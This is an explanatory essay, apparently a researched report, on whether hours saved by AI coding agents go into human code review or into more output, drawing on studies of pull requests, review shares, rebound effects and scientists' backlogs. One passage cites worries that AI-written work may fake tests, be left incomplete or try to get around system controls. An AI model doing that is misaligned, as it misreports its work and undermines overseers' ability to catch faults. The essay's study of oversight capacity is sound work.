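# Whether time saved by AI agents goes into review or into more output

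## What it means to save time, and what oversight needs

AI agents are programs that use a large language model to carry out tasks of many steps with little human help. They write software, analyse data and draft documents, often finishing in minutes what would take a person hours. People can use the time saved to produce more, or to check and understand what the agent made. They can also leave the checking to another machine, or work fewer hours. Anthropic (2025), the developer of the Claude models, surveyed its own engineers and researchers and still found it "not clear" where they had reinvested the time they reported saving.

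How people use the time saved affects oversight, meaning their ability to notice, understand and correct what an AI system has done. Oversight takes time, so if people spend all the hours that agents free up on producing more, they have more to oversee and no more time to do it.

Strictly, the time saved on a task is the hours it would have taken without AI minus the hours it takes with AI, for the same output. Output has to be held fixed because AI also changes what people choose to do. For example, a researcher might use AI to build an interactive dashboard that would have taken far longer by hand. If the researcher would never have built it by hand, AI has added to their output but saved no hours in this sense. Because value created and time saved can differ, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, asked 349 technical workers how much more value they were creating with AI rather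 than how long the same tasks would have taken without it.

### How a change to software reaches its users

Most of the evidence comes from software development, because programmers' tools keep a log of nearly everything that happens to shared code.

Work on anything large or contentious starts with a design. According to Industrial Empathy's *Design Docs at Google*, engineers at Google write an informal document before they start coding, perhaps ten to twenty pages long for a bigger project. It sets out the goals, what the team has decided not to aim for, the trade-offs, and the alternatives the team rejected. Colleagues challenge it in comment threads, or in a meeting where the author presents it to senior engineers. When the solution is obvious, programmers skip the document and write the program.

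GitHub, a widely used host of shared code, recommends a workflow in which a programmer works on a branch, a separate copy where mistakes don't harm the main version. When the change is ready, the programmer opens a pull request, a proposal to add the change to the shared code that summarizes what it does and what problem it solves. Automated tests run, and colleagues read the change and leave questions and suggestions. The author revises it and, once somebody approves, merges it into the shared code. Some projects don't allow merging without an approval. The discussion stays on file for anyone who works on the code later. Release, when users get the new version, comes after merging and can require further checks. Google's projects, for example, must have completed privacy and security reviews by launch.

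*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) lists the aims of code review as finding defects, improving the code, passing on knowledge, keeping the team aware of changes, and sharing ownership of the code. Most of these are effects on people, so a machine that found every bug would not achieve them. Review also already takes up a good part of the job. In the paper's survey of 2,590 developers at a large multinational software company, the median respondent reported spending six to ten hours a week on it.

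An agent can now do nearly everything between the design and the review. GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent* describes one that starts from a short written request or automatically on a schedule. It reads the existing code, plans the change, writes it on a branch, runs the tests and can open the pull request. It then requests a review from the person who set the task and revises its work in response to comments. In projects that require approvals, however, GitHub does not count that person's approval, so somebody else has to give one. The agent can therefore save time for the person who set the task while giving a colleague another pull request to review.

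### What people need in order to oversee the work

A reviewer can rarely judge a change from the code alone. Oversight also relies on written records, discussion of the design before work starts, and what people already understand about the system.

Suppose a payment system waits two seconds before it retries a failed charge, because an early version without the pause billed some customers twice. The code contains the pause but not the reason for it. An agent told to make checkout faster may well delete the pause, and a reviewer who joined last month may well approve the change. A decision record, which is a short note of what the team decided, why, and what it rejected, would warn them both. Storey (2026), in *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt*, calls the loss of such reasons intent debt and advises teams to write them down when they make the decision, since recovering them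 later is difficult and sometimes impossible. Working with AI can make the loss worse. A programmer and an AI assistant may settle a dozen small questions in one sitting, and according to GitHub, those decisions are lost unless someone records them. GitHub promotes its cloud agent partly because it logs every step, but a log of steps may not explain why they were taken.

Discussing a design before building it addresses a different kind of error, the well-made feature that nobody should have built. Suppose a privacy engineer reads the design of a feature that would store every user's exact location, and asks whether storing only the city would be enough. At that stage, the author can fix the problem by changing a paragraph. After launch, the company would have to rebuild a database and delete data it should never have held. According to Industrial Empathy, design review is valuable mainly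 because it finds problems while changes are still relatively easy to make. It also lets senior engineers, who cannot read every code change, influence the design.

The understanding in people's heads is the hardest of the three to see. Storey describes a student team building a software product for an entrepreneurship course. By week eight the team had stalled, because simple changes kept breaking things in unexpected places. The students blamed messy code, but none of them could explain why they had made certain design decisions or how the parts should work together. This is cognitive debt, which *Cognitive Tours* (Storey, 2026) defines as a loss of shared understanding, to the point where no one on the team can say with confidence how the system works or what a change to it will do.

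Nobody needs to understand all of a large system. In *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era*, Tavantzis, Trinkenreich and colleagues (2026) argue that the team needs to have, between them, the understanding the work requires. Their review of 76 sources, mostly practitioners' own accounts, suggests that a shortfall can build up unnoticed and is hard to detect from the product, because the code can still work and pass its tests. Reviewing is one of the ways people keep their understanding current. One developer hesitated to let an AI reviewer run unattended, telling Newman and colleagues that reviewing was their main way of knowing what was happening in the product.

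Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, call approval of AI-written work without comprehension meaningless. They worry about failures such as incomplete implementations, faked tests and attempts to get around system controls, which an approver is unlikely to spot without knowing what the code should do. That seems right, but comprehension comes in degrees, and it is hard to say what degree oversight needs. The EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their capabilities and limitations, but Bodkin and colleagues note that it does not specify well how much understanding that means.

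### One 40-hour week, spent four ways

A team works a 40-hour week and makes 10 changes. Each takes 3 hours to write and 1 hour to review. AI then cuts the writing to half an hour. The same 10 changes now take 5 hours of writing and 10 of review, so the team has saved 25 hours. It could:

- (a) spend all 25 hours on review;
- (b) keep giving each change 1 hour of review, and make as many changes as fit in the week;
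- (c) keep review at 10 hours in total, and put the other 30 into writing;
- (d) stop after 15 hours.

| | Changes | Total review | Review per change | Hours worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 10 | 10 hours | 1 hour | 40 |
| (a) | 10 | 35 hours | 3.5 hours | 40 |
| (b) | about 27 | about 27 hours | 1 hour | 40 |
| (c) | 60 | 10 hours | 10 minutes | 40 |
| (d) | 10 | 10 hours | 1 hour | 15 |

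Whether the team now does more review depends on the measure. Under (b), total review hours nearly triple, and reviewing grows from a quarter of the week to two-thirds, yet each change gets no more attention than before. Under (c), a manager could truthfully report that the team had not cut its review time, even though each change got a sixth of the scrutiny it got before.

The share of changes reviewed can also vary, though it is 100% in every row of the table. The team in (c) might decide that 10 minutes per change is useless, and instead spend an hour on each of 10 changes and no time on the other 50. Total review hours and hours per reviewed change would then both match the week before AI, but the team would merge five in six changes without review. A claim that review has gone up or down therefore has to specify total hours, hours per change, or the share of changes reviewed, because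 these can move in opposite directions.

The example generously assumes that an hour is enough to review a change, whoever or whatever wrote it. A programmer who wrote code by hand can usually explain it to the reviewer, but perhaps nobody can yet explain an agent's code. If a proper review of an agent's change takes 2 hours, the saving drops from 25 hours to 15, and if it takes 3.5 hours, the team saves nothing. Option (a) could therefore describe a team that uses the time it saved to take extra care, or a team that never saved any time.

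*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer had set a goal of doubling engineers' output with AI. The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the share reviewed by at least one person other than the author fell from 89% to 68%. Together, these figures imply that people reviewed roughly 2.4 times as many pull requests as before, so the same data would support a claim that human review had either grown or shrunk. The share of pull requests with a substantive review, meaning one with a comment written by a person, fell from 39% to 21%.

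None of those figures is in hours. Logs of code review record who approved a change and when, but not how long they looked at it, so researchers rely on indirect evidence such as comments. Bodkin and colleagues studied open-source AI projects and found that, among pull requests with no detected AI use, the share that people reviewed held at about 80% between early 2024 and mid-2026, while human comments per line of code roughly halved. Measuring only the share reviewed would have missed this drop. Fewer comments could also mean cleaner code, and Bodkin and colleagues treat a drop of this kind as a reason to look closer rather than as proof that reviewers have stopped paying attention.

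### Four views of where the time goes

Workers' own estimates of how much time they save are weak evidence. They have to compare the week they had with an imagined week without AI, and experienced developers in an earlier trial overestimated how much AI had helped them. Running several agents at once makes the problem worse, because an hour of work can't be assigned to a single task. In a February 2026 notice, which Conffab reposted as *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, METR judged its own measurements of time per task unreliable for developers who work this way.

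The measurements are loose enough to leave four views plausible. One is that people do more of whatever starts to take less time, so the saved hours go into output, as in (b) or (c). Another is that when writing is quick, human judgment becomes scarce, so people should spend more of their time on review, which favors (a). A third is that AI should do the reviewing as well, in which case each change would take only half an hour of human time, all of it writing, and the team could make 80 a week. The most skeptical view is that workers keep the time for themselves, as in (d), or that most of the 25 hours were never saved.

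## The view that saved time turns into more output

The idea that people do more of whatever becomes cheaper is much older than AI. In *The Coal Question* (1865), the English economist William Stanley Jevons argued that more efficient engines and furnaces would increase Britain's coal use, although people worried about a shortage were often told that efficiency would make the supply last. When a blast furnace needs less coal for each ton of iron, ironmaking becomes more profitable, so investors build more furnaces. The price of iron then falls, customers buy more of it, and the additional furnaces eventually burn more coal than the better design saves.

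Jevons's most striking figures come from Scotland, where ironmakers cut the coal they used per ton of iron to less than a third of its former level, and total coal use rose tenfold. This means Scotland must have been making about thirty times as much iron, or more. Cheaper smelting probably can't explain all of that growth. A writer Jevons quotes on the expansion of the iron trade attributes it only "in some part" to the new smelting process.

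Demand for coal could also appear where there had been none. Thomas Savery's early steam engine wasted so much heat that hardly anyone could afford to run it. Jevons wrote that "it consumed no coal, because its rate of consumption was too high". The researcher's AI-built dashboard is similar. Nobody spent time on it before AI, so any time the researcher now spends on it, or a colleague spends checking it, is extra.

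Jevons himself drew the parallel with labor. New machines put people out of work at first, but the cheaper goods sold so well that employers eventually wanted more workers, and seamstresses often earned more with sewing machines than they had before. He made an exception for coal burned at home, about a third of the total. He thought most of the coal families saved would stay in the ground for later generations, presumably because heating a home doesn't produce goods that a family could sell more of.

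### Rebound when the resource is time

To apply the argument to working time, let t be the hours of human work that one unit of output takes, such as a pull request or a report. Suppose the number of units people want varies as t⁻ᵉ, where e measures how strongly demand responds when a unit becomes quicker to make. Total working time is the time per unit multiplied by the number of units, so it varies as t × t⁻ᵉ = t¹⁻ᵉ.

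If t halves and demand does not respond (e = 0), total time also halves. With e = 0.5, output rises by 41%, and total time falls by 29% instead of 50%. Economists call the lost part of an expected saving the rebound, which here is about 41% of the saving. With e = 1, output doubles and total time stays the same. With e = 1.5, output nearly triples, and people spend 41% more time on the work than they did before AI. An increase in total use is called backfire, or the Jevons paradox.

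The output view can be right without backfire, because output grows at any e above zero, even when total hours fall, and reviewers then have more to read. For the earlier team with the 40-hour week, AI cut the time per change from 4 hours to 1.5. If the team keeps spending an hour reviewing each change, its week depends on e as follows.

| | Changes | Writing hours | Review hours | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
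| Before AI | 10 | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| e = 0 | 10 | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| e = 0.5 | 16.3 | 8.2 | 16.3 | 24.5 |
| e = 1 | 26.7 | 13.3 | 26.7 | 40 |
| e = 1.5 | 43.5 | 21.8 | 43.5 | 65.3 |

At e = 0.5, the team works 15.5 fewer hours than before but needs 6.3 more hours for review. At e = 1.5, the work no longer fits into the week, so the team has to hire, stay late or review less carefully.

The table assumes that people count a colleague's review time as well as their own when they decide how many changes to make, and they may well not. Someone who hands a task to an agent spends half an hour on it, a sixth of what it used to take, and a colleague reviews the result. If demand for changes responds only to that half hour, then at e = 1 the team makes 60 changes. Reviewing them properly would take 60 hours, compared with the 10 hours the team spent on review before AI.

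A single exponent is a simplification, because e surely differs from task to task. A company needs one set of annual accounts however quickly its staff can draft them, so e there is close to zero. But many software teams have a long list of fixes and features they have never got round to. Managers can also order a given level of output, as they did at the company that He and colleagues studied. Pull requests there roughly tripled, so total hours spent on them can have fallen only if each one took less than about a third of the human time it used to, including review.

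Time also differs from coal in that its supply is fixed at 24 hours a day. When people spend longer on one activity, they have to take the time from another, such as rest, meetings or reading each other's work.

### Longer and denser days

In 1930 the economist John Maynard Keynes predicted that within a century people would work 15 hours a week, which comes to 780 hours a year. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) points out that an hour of work now produces several times what it did then, yet workers in the countries covered by OECD figures averaged between about 1,330 and 2,200 hours in 2024. People have evidently taken much of the gain as more goods and services. But the split between output and free time doesn't seem to be fixed, since workers at the bottom of the range worked about 40% fewer hours than those at the top.

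Aruna Ranganathan and Xingqi Maggie Ye, of the business school at UC Berkeley, describe how work can expand within a single day. From April to December 2025, they studied a US technology company of about 200 people whose staff had broad access to generative AI. They published early findings in *Harvard Business Review* in February 2026, and Ye explained the method in an interview with Laura Counts of the same school. Ye regularly watched people work on site, attended their meetings, and conducted more than 40 interviews in which employees described how they worked and what had changed since AI arrived.

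People took on tasks that a colleague would once have done, or that nobody would have attempted. They sent prompts at lunch, before meetings and in the evening, so they worked through what used to be breaks. They also kept more tasks going at once, with AI running in the background while they reviewed code or sat in a meeting. Often nobody had asked them to do any of this. Ye told Counts that employees described a sense of momentum while prompting and experimenting, but that some felt busier and more stretched when they reflected on the job as a whole.

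Willison (2026), a programmer, describes much the same experience in his response to the findings, *AI Doesn't Reduce Work—It Intensifies It*. He gets a great deal done by running two or three projects in parallel, but after an hour or two he has almost no mental energy left for the day. A passage he quotes from the article also mentions "frequent checking of AI outputs", so some of the additional work was checking, which people did alongside a growing number of open tasks.

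Observing one company without a comparison group is a good way to see how work expands, but it can't show how much of the expansion AI caused or how common such expansion is at other companies.

For the wider workforce, Jiang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *AI and the Extended Workday*, used answers from about 124,000 people in the American Time Use Survey between 2004 and 2023. Each respondent accounts for one day in 15-minute blocks. The survey has no questions about AI, so they estimated how exposed each occupation was to it. For the full two decades, they had a language model compare descriptions of each occupation's tasks with the text of highly cited AI patents. For the arrival of ChatGPT in late 2022, they used an existing rating of which occupations' tasks it could help with.

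They then compared an occupation a quarter of the way up the exposure ranking with one three-quarters of the way up. After ChatGPT's release, the workweek in the more exposed occupation grew by 3.75 hours relative to the other, and its workers lost 3.85 hours of leisure. Over the full two decades, the more exposed occupation worked 2.25 hours a week longer. That difference shrank to about 1.15 hours when the researchers controlled for lasting differences between occupations. The lost leisure was mostly time away from screens, such as socializing and relaxing.

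The pattern fits the output view well in one respect. The link with longer hours was somewhat stronger when Jiang and colleagues ranked occupations by how far AI complements people's work rather than replacing it, and wages were also higher in occupations where AI complements work more. People seem to have worked longer where each hour had become more productive, which the researchers compare with Jevons. They found no sign that the remaining staff were covering for colleagues who had lost their jobs. But they attribute part of the effect to closer monitoring by employers and to workers' weak bargaining power, so the longer hours would partly reflect employers' leverage over their staff as well as demand for what the staff produce.

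The 3.75-hour increase looks too large for ChatGPT alone to have caused. In a McKinsey survey that the paper cites, only a third of respondents' organizations had adopted generative AI in 2023. If people who didn't use it kept the same hours, those who did must have worked far more than 3.75 extra hours a week. Another change to the same desk jobs that year, such as a return to the office, may have contributed. The 1.15-hour figure does not depend on a single year, but most of the AI behind it had little to do with chatbots, let alone agents. Both figures also leave out the technology sector, so we can't infer much from them about the programmers who supply most of the other evidence.

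### Which work gets the time

If people don't work longer, added output has to displace something they used to do. Evidence from before agents suggests that for some programmers, this included reviewing. In June 2022, GitHub released Copilot, which at the time suggested code as a programmer typed. GitHub gave free access to maintainers, the people who look after a shared project, if their project made the cutoff in an undisclosed ranking. In *Generative AI and the Nature of Work*, Hoffmann, Boysel and colleagues (2024) compared maintainers who just qualified with those who just missed out, and followed them until July 2024.

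Among maintainers who qualified for free access to Copilot, coding's share of logged activity rose by 5.4 percentage points, or about 12%, while project management's share fell by 10 points, or about 25%. Project management includes answering users' questions, organizing tasks and reviewing other people's pull requests, and the maintainers with free access did less reviewing. They also dealt with far fewer people. Hoffmann and colleagues welcome the shift because overburdened maintainers had said in earlier surveys that they would rather write code. They suggest that Copilot could answer questions programmers would otherwise have asked one another.

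These are counts of actions, so a quick upload of code can count as much as an afternoon spent on a difficult review. A shift of 10 points is also hard to believe. By the paper's figures, free access raised the share of maintainers who ever used Copilot from about 10% to 16%. Project management made up about 40% of activity, so even if every maintainer who used Copilot had stopped doing it entirely, the average would have dropped by only 6 or 7 points. Two other statistical methods produced a shift in the same direction, but the 10-point figure probably reflects something besides the maintainers' own use of Copilot.

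More recently, DX (2026), a company that sells software for measuring the productivity of engineering teams, reported that developers were saving 6.1 hours a week in the second quarter of 2026, up from 3 hours in the third quarter of 2025. To see whether the time was going into new features, DX compared the share of engineering effort spent on new capabilities rather than maintenance with 15 measures of how teams work, using data from more than 500 customers. Teams that produced more with AI devoted only slightly more of their effort to new capabilities (a coefficient of 0.16). The whole model explained only 13% of the differences between companies.

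In the announcement of its quarterly report, DX (2026) wrote that the share of time going to new features held at roughly 57–58% for a year while reported time savings rose. DX presents this as a failure to turn saved time into innovation, but it is poor evidence against the output view, because a team that doubled both its features and its maintenance would have the same share. Maintenance might well grow in step with features, since every new feature has to be maintained. The flat share does count against the hope that AI would handle maintenance and leave people free to invent things.

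The hours also call for caution. They are developers' own estimates, and DX is inconsistent about which developers they cover, since the announcement gives "over 6 hours" for heavy users only. Differences in AI output accounted for 63% of the variation in reported savings, which could mean that teams who use AI more save more time, or that developers count their extra output as time saved. DX's *State of AI Impact in Engineering* (2026) advises managers to track time savings alongside the share of work going to new features. DX sells a product that tracks both, so it gains if managers worry that saved hours are disappearing.

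Atlassian's *Reimagining software development around an AI-native SDLC* says that developers were putting the time they saved into code quality, engineering culture and documentation. In the company's 2025 survey, 99% of developers said they were saving meaningful time each week. If Atlassian's account were typical, review and understanding might be gaining from AI. But Atlassian sells AI tools to developers, and people asked how they use saved time may name the uses they are proudest of. A large move toward quality and documentation should also have reduced the share of time spent on new features. That share did not fall in DX's data, although the two companies surveyed different groups of developers.

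### Whether more output is a problem

One objection is that more output may be what everyone wants. Companies mostly buy AI tools to get more done, and their customers would like the bugs fixed. Similarly, Jevons believed that growing coal use had made Britain prosperous, but he worried that it would make the coal run out sooner.

The objection is right about much of the output. A team that spends its saved hours writing tests, deleting unused code or building a better alarm for failed payments produces more output and also makes the system easier to oversee. A prototype that the team will soon throw away may need no review. A manager can learn very little from counting pull requests about whether the additional ones were a good use of time.

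When Counts asked why an employer should mind if staff volunteer to do more, Ye replied that the gain may not last. Extra effort becomes the expected standard, which pushes people to take on still more. With constant switching and less time to recover, their judgment can suffer and they can make more mistakes. This is a serious concern for oversight, since the person approving an agent's work at the end of such a day is supposed to catch its errors. Ye's answer is still a prediction, though. People got busier over eight months at one company, but it would take a longer study with a record of mistakes to show that their judgment got worse.

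A stronger reply is that the person who assigns work to an agent doesn't spend all the time it takes. Suppose a small change to a settings page is worth about an hour of the team's time. One person spends half an hour getting an agent to make it, and a colleague spends an hour reviewing it. The change takes more time than it is worth, but the person who assigned it sees only the half hour. So the team can easily make changes it would have turned down if anyone had added up the total time, even if everyone on it cares only about increasing output. The colleague can hide the problem by approving the change after five minutes. Everyone then thinks the change took little time, until it breaks something and nobody on the team knows how it works.

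## The view that cheap output makes review worth more of people's time

Suppose AI lets a team write 80 changes a week, but the team has time to review only 30. Writing an 81st change gains nothing, because it joins a queue of 50, while one more hour of review lets the team finish one more change. As long as people do the reviewing, faster writing makes each hour of review more valuable, so a sensible organization should move people from writing to review.

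Economists call the slow stage a weak link, meaning that it limits total output because the other stages cannot substitute for it. A bakery that buys a faster mixer but keeps its old oven won't sell much more bread. If the argument holds for software, AI should greatly increase the amount of code people write but have a smaller effect on later stages that still depend on human work.

### From lines of code to finished software

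In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) tested this prediction on more than 100,000 developers who use GitHub. They combined public records of the developers' work with internal Microsoft data on who used GitHub's AI tools and when. The study covers three generations of tools. The first was autocomplete, as in early Copilot. The other two, which followed in 2025, are agents that edit code under a developer's supervision and agents that work alone and return a finished pull request.

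The researchers matched each adopter with a developer who had opened a pull request on the same date one year earlier and had been about as active over the preceding 12 weeks. Developers tend to try a new tool when they are starting a busy stretch of work, so a before-and-after comparison of adopters alone would exaggerate the effect. The researchers went back a year because many developers who seemed not to use AI in 2025 may have been using it privately. They then compared how each developer's weekly output changed from their earlier average. Before adoption, the two groups followed the same trend.

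The table gives the estimated effects 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. A commit is a saved bundle of related changes with a short description.

| | Autocomplete | Agents alongside the developer | Agents working alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% | +658% |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% | +52% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% |
| Pull requests opened | +11% | +65% | +72% |
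| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | not measured |

The last column counts only what the agents contributed, as a percentage of the developer's earlier output, so it adds to the other two columns. Together, the three generations raise commits by about 180%, but projects by only 50% and releases by 30%.

Some of the increase could still come from developers adopting a tool just as they get busy. To check, Demirer and colleagues ran the same analysis on two products without AI. A paid GitHub subscription had no lasting effect on commits. Adopting Docker, which packages software to run the same way on different machines, was followed by a lasting increase of about 23%. Even if timing explains all of that increase, an effect of that size would account for only a small part of the 109% increase for agents that work alongside a developer.

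These figures are averages of individual percentage changes, so a developer who goes from one commit a week to two counts as much as one who goes from 20 to 40. Agents working alongside the most active quarter of developers raised their commits by 62%. Those developers write most of the code, so total code probably grew less than the averages suggest.

The estimate for releases is less reliable than the others because most developers had released nothing in the weeks before they adopted a tool, and the researchers had to leave them out. Releases rose by 29% among users of Anthropic's Claude Code, but hardly at all among users of OpenAI's Codex or GitHub's own agent. The number of releases is also a crude measure of finished work, since a team that releases a new version every month may keep to that schedule after adopting AI and include more in each version.

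Most of the shrinkage in the table happens before colleagues normally start reviewing, as the gain falls from 741% to 65% between writing code and opening a pull request. Developers' own checking may account for part of that drop. Another part may come from agents writing long-winded code, which inflates the count of lines, as Demirer and colleagues acknowledge. Colleagues review the code between the opening of the pull request and the software's release, and the gain drops from 65% to 20% over that period. But testing the product and deciding when to release it also happen then. The study is good evidence that human work after the code is written limits output, but weaker evidence that review in particular does.

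The limit may even lie outside the company. New apps on Apple's App Store rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month in 2023 and 2024 to about 100,000 in April 2026, but the total number of ratings that each month's new apps received in their first three months did not grow. The share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%. Demirer and colleagues can't tell whether the additional apps are worse or people have no attention to spare for them. More testing and review would help if the apps are worse, but if attention is the limit, a company would gain little from finishing more software, however it divides its staff.

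### What an elasticity of 0.25 implies

The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. At zero, the inputs are useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes, and as the value rises, more of one can better make up for a shortage of the other. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of 0.25 between the output of one stage and the human effort that the next stage adds. So if code became 10% cheaper relative to human effort, a company trying to keep its costs down would use only about 2.5% more code per hour of effort.

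The consequences are easier to see in a simplified version with a single stage. X is the amount of code, L is the human effort of checking and finishing it, and Y is the finished output. All three start at 1.

Y = (0.5 X⁻³ + 0.5 L⁻³)^(−1/3)

The exponent −3 follows from the elasticity, since (0.25 − 1) / 0.25 = −3. The equal weights of 0.5 are only illustrative. If the amount of code, X, doubles and L stays the same, X⁻³ falls from 1 to 1/8, the bracket falls to 0.5625, and output, Y, rises from 1 to 1.21, or 21%. If X grows without limit, X⁻³ approaches 0, the bracket approaches 0.5, and Y approaches 1.26, a gain of only 26%.

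Human effort becomes more valuable as the amount of code grows. At the start, 1% more of either raises output by about 0.5%. Once the amount of code has doubled, 1% more code adds only about 0.1%, while 1% more human effort adds about 0.9%.

The 26% cap applies only if nobody changes how they spend their time. Suppose a team splits a 40-hour week equally between writing and checking, and AI then makes writing six times as fast, as it did for the earlier team.

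| | Hours writing | Hours checking | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 20 | 20 | 100 |
| With AI, same hours | 20 | 20 | 126 |
| With AI, best split | 8 | 32 | 185 |

The team more than triples its gain by moving 12 hours from writing to checking. This is the best reason to think that a company that cares only about output would still put more time into checking.

The result holds only if the elasticity is below 1. At exactly 1, the best split would stay at 20 hours each, however fast writing became. Above 1, the team should spend more of its time writing. The result also depends on checking staying slow. If AI also made checking six times as fast, the best split would go back to 20 hours each.

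Demirer and colleagues call their model highly stylized and treat their elasticity estimate of 0.25 as suggestive. They took the rise in lines of code under autocomplete as given, then chose the elasticity and a weight of 0.75 on the earlier stage's output to match autocomplete's effects on the five later measures. They also assumed that people put the same effort into the later stages as before. That may be wrong, since Hoffmann and colleagues found that maintainers with free access to Copilot moved away from reviewing and other project management. If the adopters in Demirer and colleagues' study did the same, releases grew slowly partly because people put less effort into the later stages, and the true elasticity could be higher than 0.25.

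The fitted model also can't fully explain the gains seen with agents. With a weight of 0.75 at each of five later stages, even unlimited code would raise releases by only about 9%, yet releases rose 20% among developers who worked alongside agents. Demirer and colleagues find similar gaps at earlier stages and think this suggests that agents help with more than writing code. They expect the bottleneck to keep moving toward the end of the process as AI improves. A company that retrains its programmers as reviewers is therefore assuming that AI won't soon greatly reduce the time people need to spend on review too.

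### Scientists and their untested ideas

Research has a similar chain of stages, from an idea to an experiment to a result that others can rely on. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and the United Kingdom. Those who saved time on balance reported saving an average of nearly seven hours a week with AI, according to THE Journal's *AI's Productivity Gains in Science Tempered by Time Spent Validating Outputs* (2026). About 41% of respondents said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about a quarter said it had shrunk.

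Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, adds that 44% thought their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage, such as running experiments or collecting data. The scientists came from online panels, so the sample may contain too many frequent AI users.

Some of the saved time goes to checking. Codreanu told Hall that among scientists who save time with AI, 89% spend more than a tenth of that time checking AI output, and 46% spend more than a quarter. The typical scientist therefore spends between a tenth and a quarter of it on checking, or about 40 to 105 minutes for someone who saves seven hours. Codreanu and colleagues report that scientists put most of the saved time into more research, so new work seems to get more of it than checking does. Using AI also creates some of this checking, since scientists who did the work themselves would have had no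 AI output to check.

Research and checking can overlap, though. Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, an interview with Codreanu, points out that in laboratory fields, checking a model's prediction means running the experiment. A biologist who spends a free afternoon testing a predicted protein function is both doing more research and reviewing the AI's output.

Scientists may be able to move their time to the slow stage, but many backlogs are still growing, likely in part because an hour saved at a desk doesn't provide laboratory equipment or make cells grow faster. James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford, told Hall that only a few kinds of experiments can be automated so far, mostly in chemistry, and that work with animals is much harder. Testing may be worth more than it used to be, but expanding it can take money as well as researchers' time. Google DeepMind's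 *Conjecture Machines* (2026) says the biggest question for policymakers and science funders is how to validate AI-generated ideas.

The backlog might also matter less than it seems, since a growing list of weak ideas would not mean science was being held back. Codreanu told Gamble that the survey did not examine the quality of the hypotheses, although he suspects many are worth considering.

Scientists' use of ChatGPT gives some support to the idea that people direct their attention where judgment matters. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analyzed more than half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. On average, the scientists followed up on about a third of their requests by asking the AI to clarify, check or revise its answer. For the same kind of task, they did so more often when the request called for more scientific expertise.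 They may also have carefully checked some of the other answers outside the chat. But we can't tell from the messages whether scientists spend more time checking than they did before AI.

### Whether more valuable work gets more time

Review can become more valuable without anyone spending more time on it. Some reviewers report focusing more on design and intent, but there is little direct evidence that developers have put their saved hours into this kind of work. The clearest claim still comes from Atlassian, a vendor, which concluded from its own survey that developers were using the time for quality and documentation.

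Atlassian's more detailed figures do little to support it. The company asked more than 6,200 of its own developers how much time AI coding assistants saved them each week, but their answers can't show how they used that time. It then calculated that its AI agent, Rovo Dev, would save a ten-person team 20 to 30 hours a week, and said all of those hours were reinvested in higher-value work such as design decisions and debugging.

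Atlassian found that code repositories that adopted Rovo Dev merged 19% more pull requests a month than similar repositories that had not. The company had not yet measured quality rigorously. The increase doesn't rule out more careful review, but it is what one would expect if the saved time went into more output.

The weak-link argument assumes that people can't skip the check. In the model that Demirer and colleagues use, AI output that nobody reviews adds nothing to production. That is roughly true of a new drug candidate, which is of little use until somebody tests it. But a software change can go into the product without anyone reading it, and it will often work. At the company that set out to double its output, the share of pull requests with human review fell, rather than a growing queue forcing managers to find more reviewers.

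Whether a team skips review depends on who bears the consequences when something goes wrong. Suppose an hour of careful review has a 1 in 20 chance of catching a fault that would take 100 hours to repair. On average, that hour saves the company five. But if the team that made the change would do only a tenth of the repair work, and support staff and other teams would do the rest, the hour saves the team only half an hour. A team with a deadline could reasonably skip the review, even though the company loses by it. The same problem can arise between a company and its customers. If a fault exposes customers' private data, the customers may bear most of the harm, so even a company that weighs its own losses carefully can do too little review.

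The argument should work better where the people who choose how much to produce also deal with the failures. A small team that has to get up at night when its own software breaks has good reason to use the time it saves to check its work.

Whether review gets more time also depends on what a company rewards. Demirer and colleagues found that lines of code rose more than eightfold among developers working alongside agents, while releases rose by a fifth. A manager who rewards lines of code would see a large gain and no bottleneck. One who rewards releases would want to know what was holding them up, but might still not care much about review, since a faulty release counts as much as a sound one. People will spend more time on review only if someone is rewarded for software that keeps working, or penalized when it doesn't.

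Academic science has a similar problem. Aiken (2026) argues that its incentives reward speed and volume, which makes AI tools attractive regardless of their effect on rigor or understanding. In a 2025 survey that Aiken cites, 58% of researchers worldwide used AI tools in their work, but only 22% of American respondents thought the tools would improve its quality. Many researchers presumably used AI for other reasons, such as keeping up with colleagues who publish faster.

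Even a company that suffers all the consequences of poor review and rewards the right things has alternatives to spending more human time on review. In *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, Eastwood reports Demirer's suggestion that managers make teams smaller and move resources to the end of the process, where people merge, release and maintain software. That fits the case for review fairly well, although companies may have to retrain programmers or hire new staff to get the right skills. But Demirer also suggests looking for places where AI can take over slow human steps, and Eastwood's examples include the red tape around approvals. If review is holding up a company's releases, the company has much the same reason to automate review as it had to automate writing code.

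## The view that AI should do the reviewing

If a team's agents write 80 changes a week and its people can review only 30, the team could also hand the reviewing to agents. *The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, 2026) makes the fullest case for this. It calls the usual arrangement, in which AI writes the code and people must review it, a dead end. People don't read faster because agents write faster, so the queue grows until reviewers approve changes because the code looks right and the tests pass. Review then still delays the work but no longer provides a real check.

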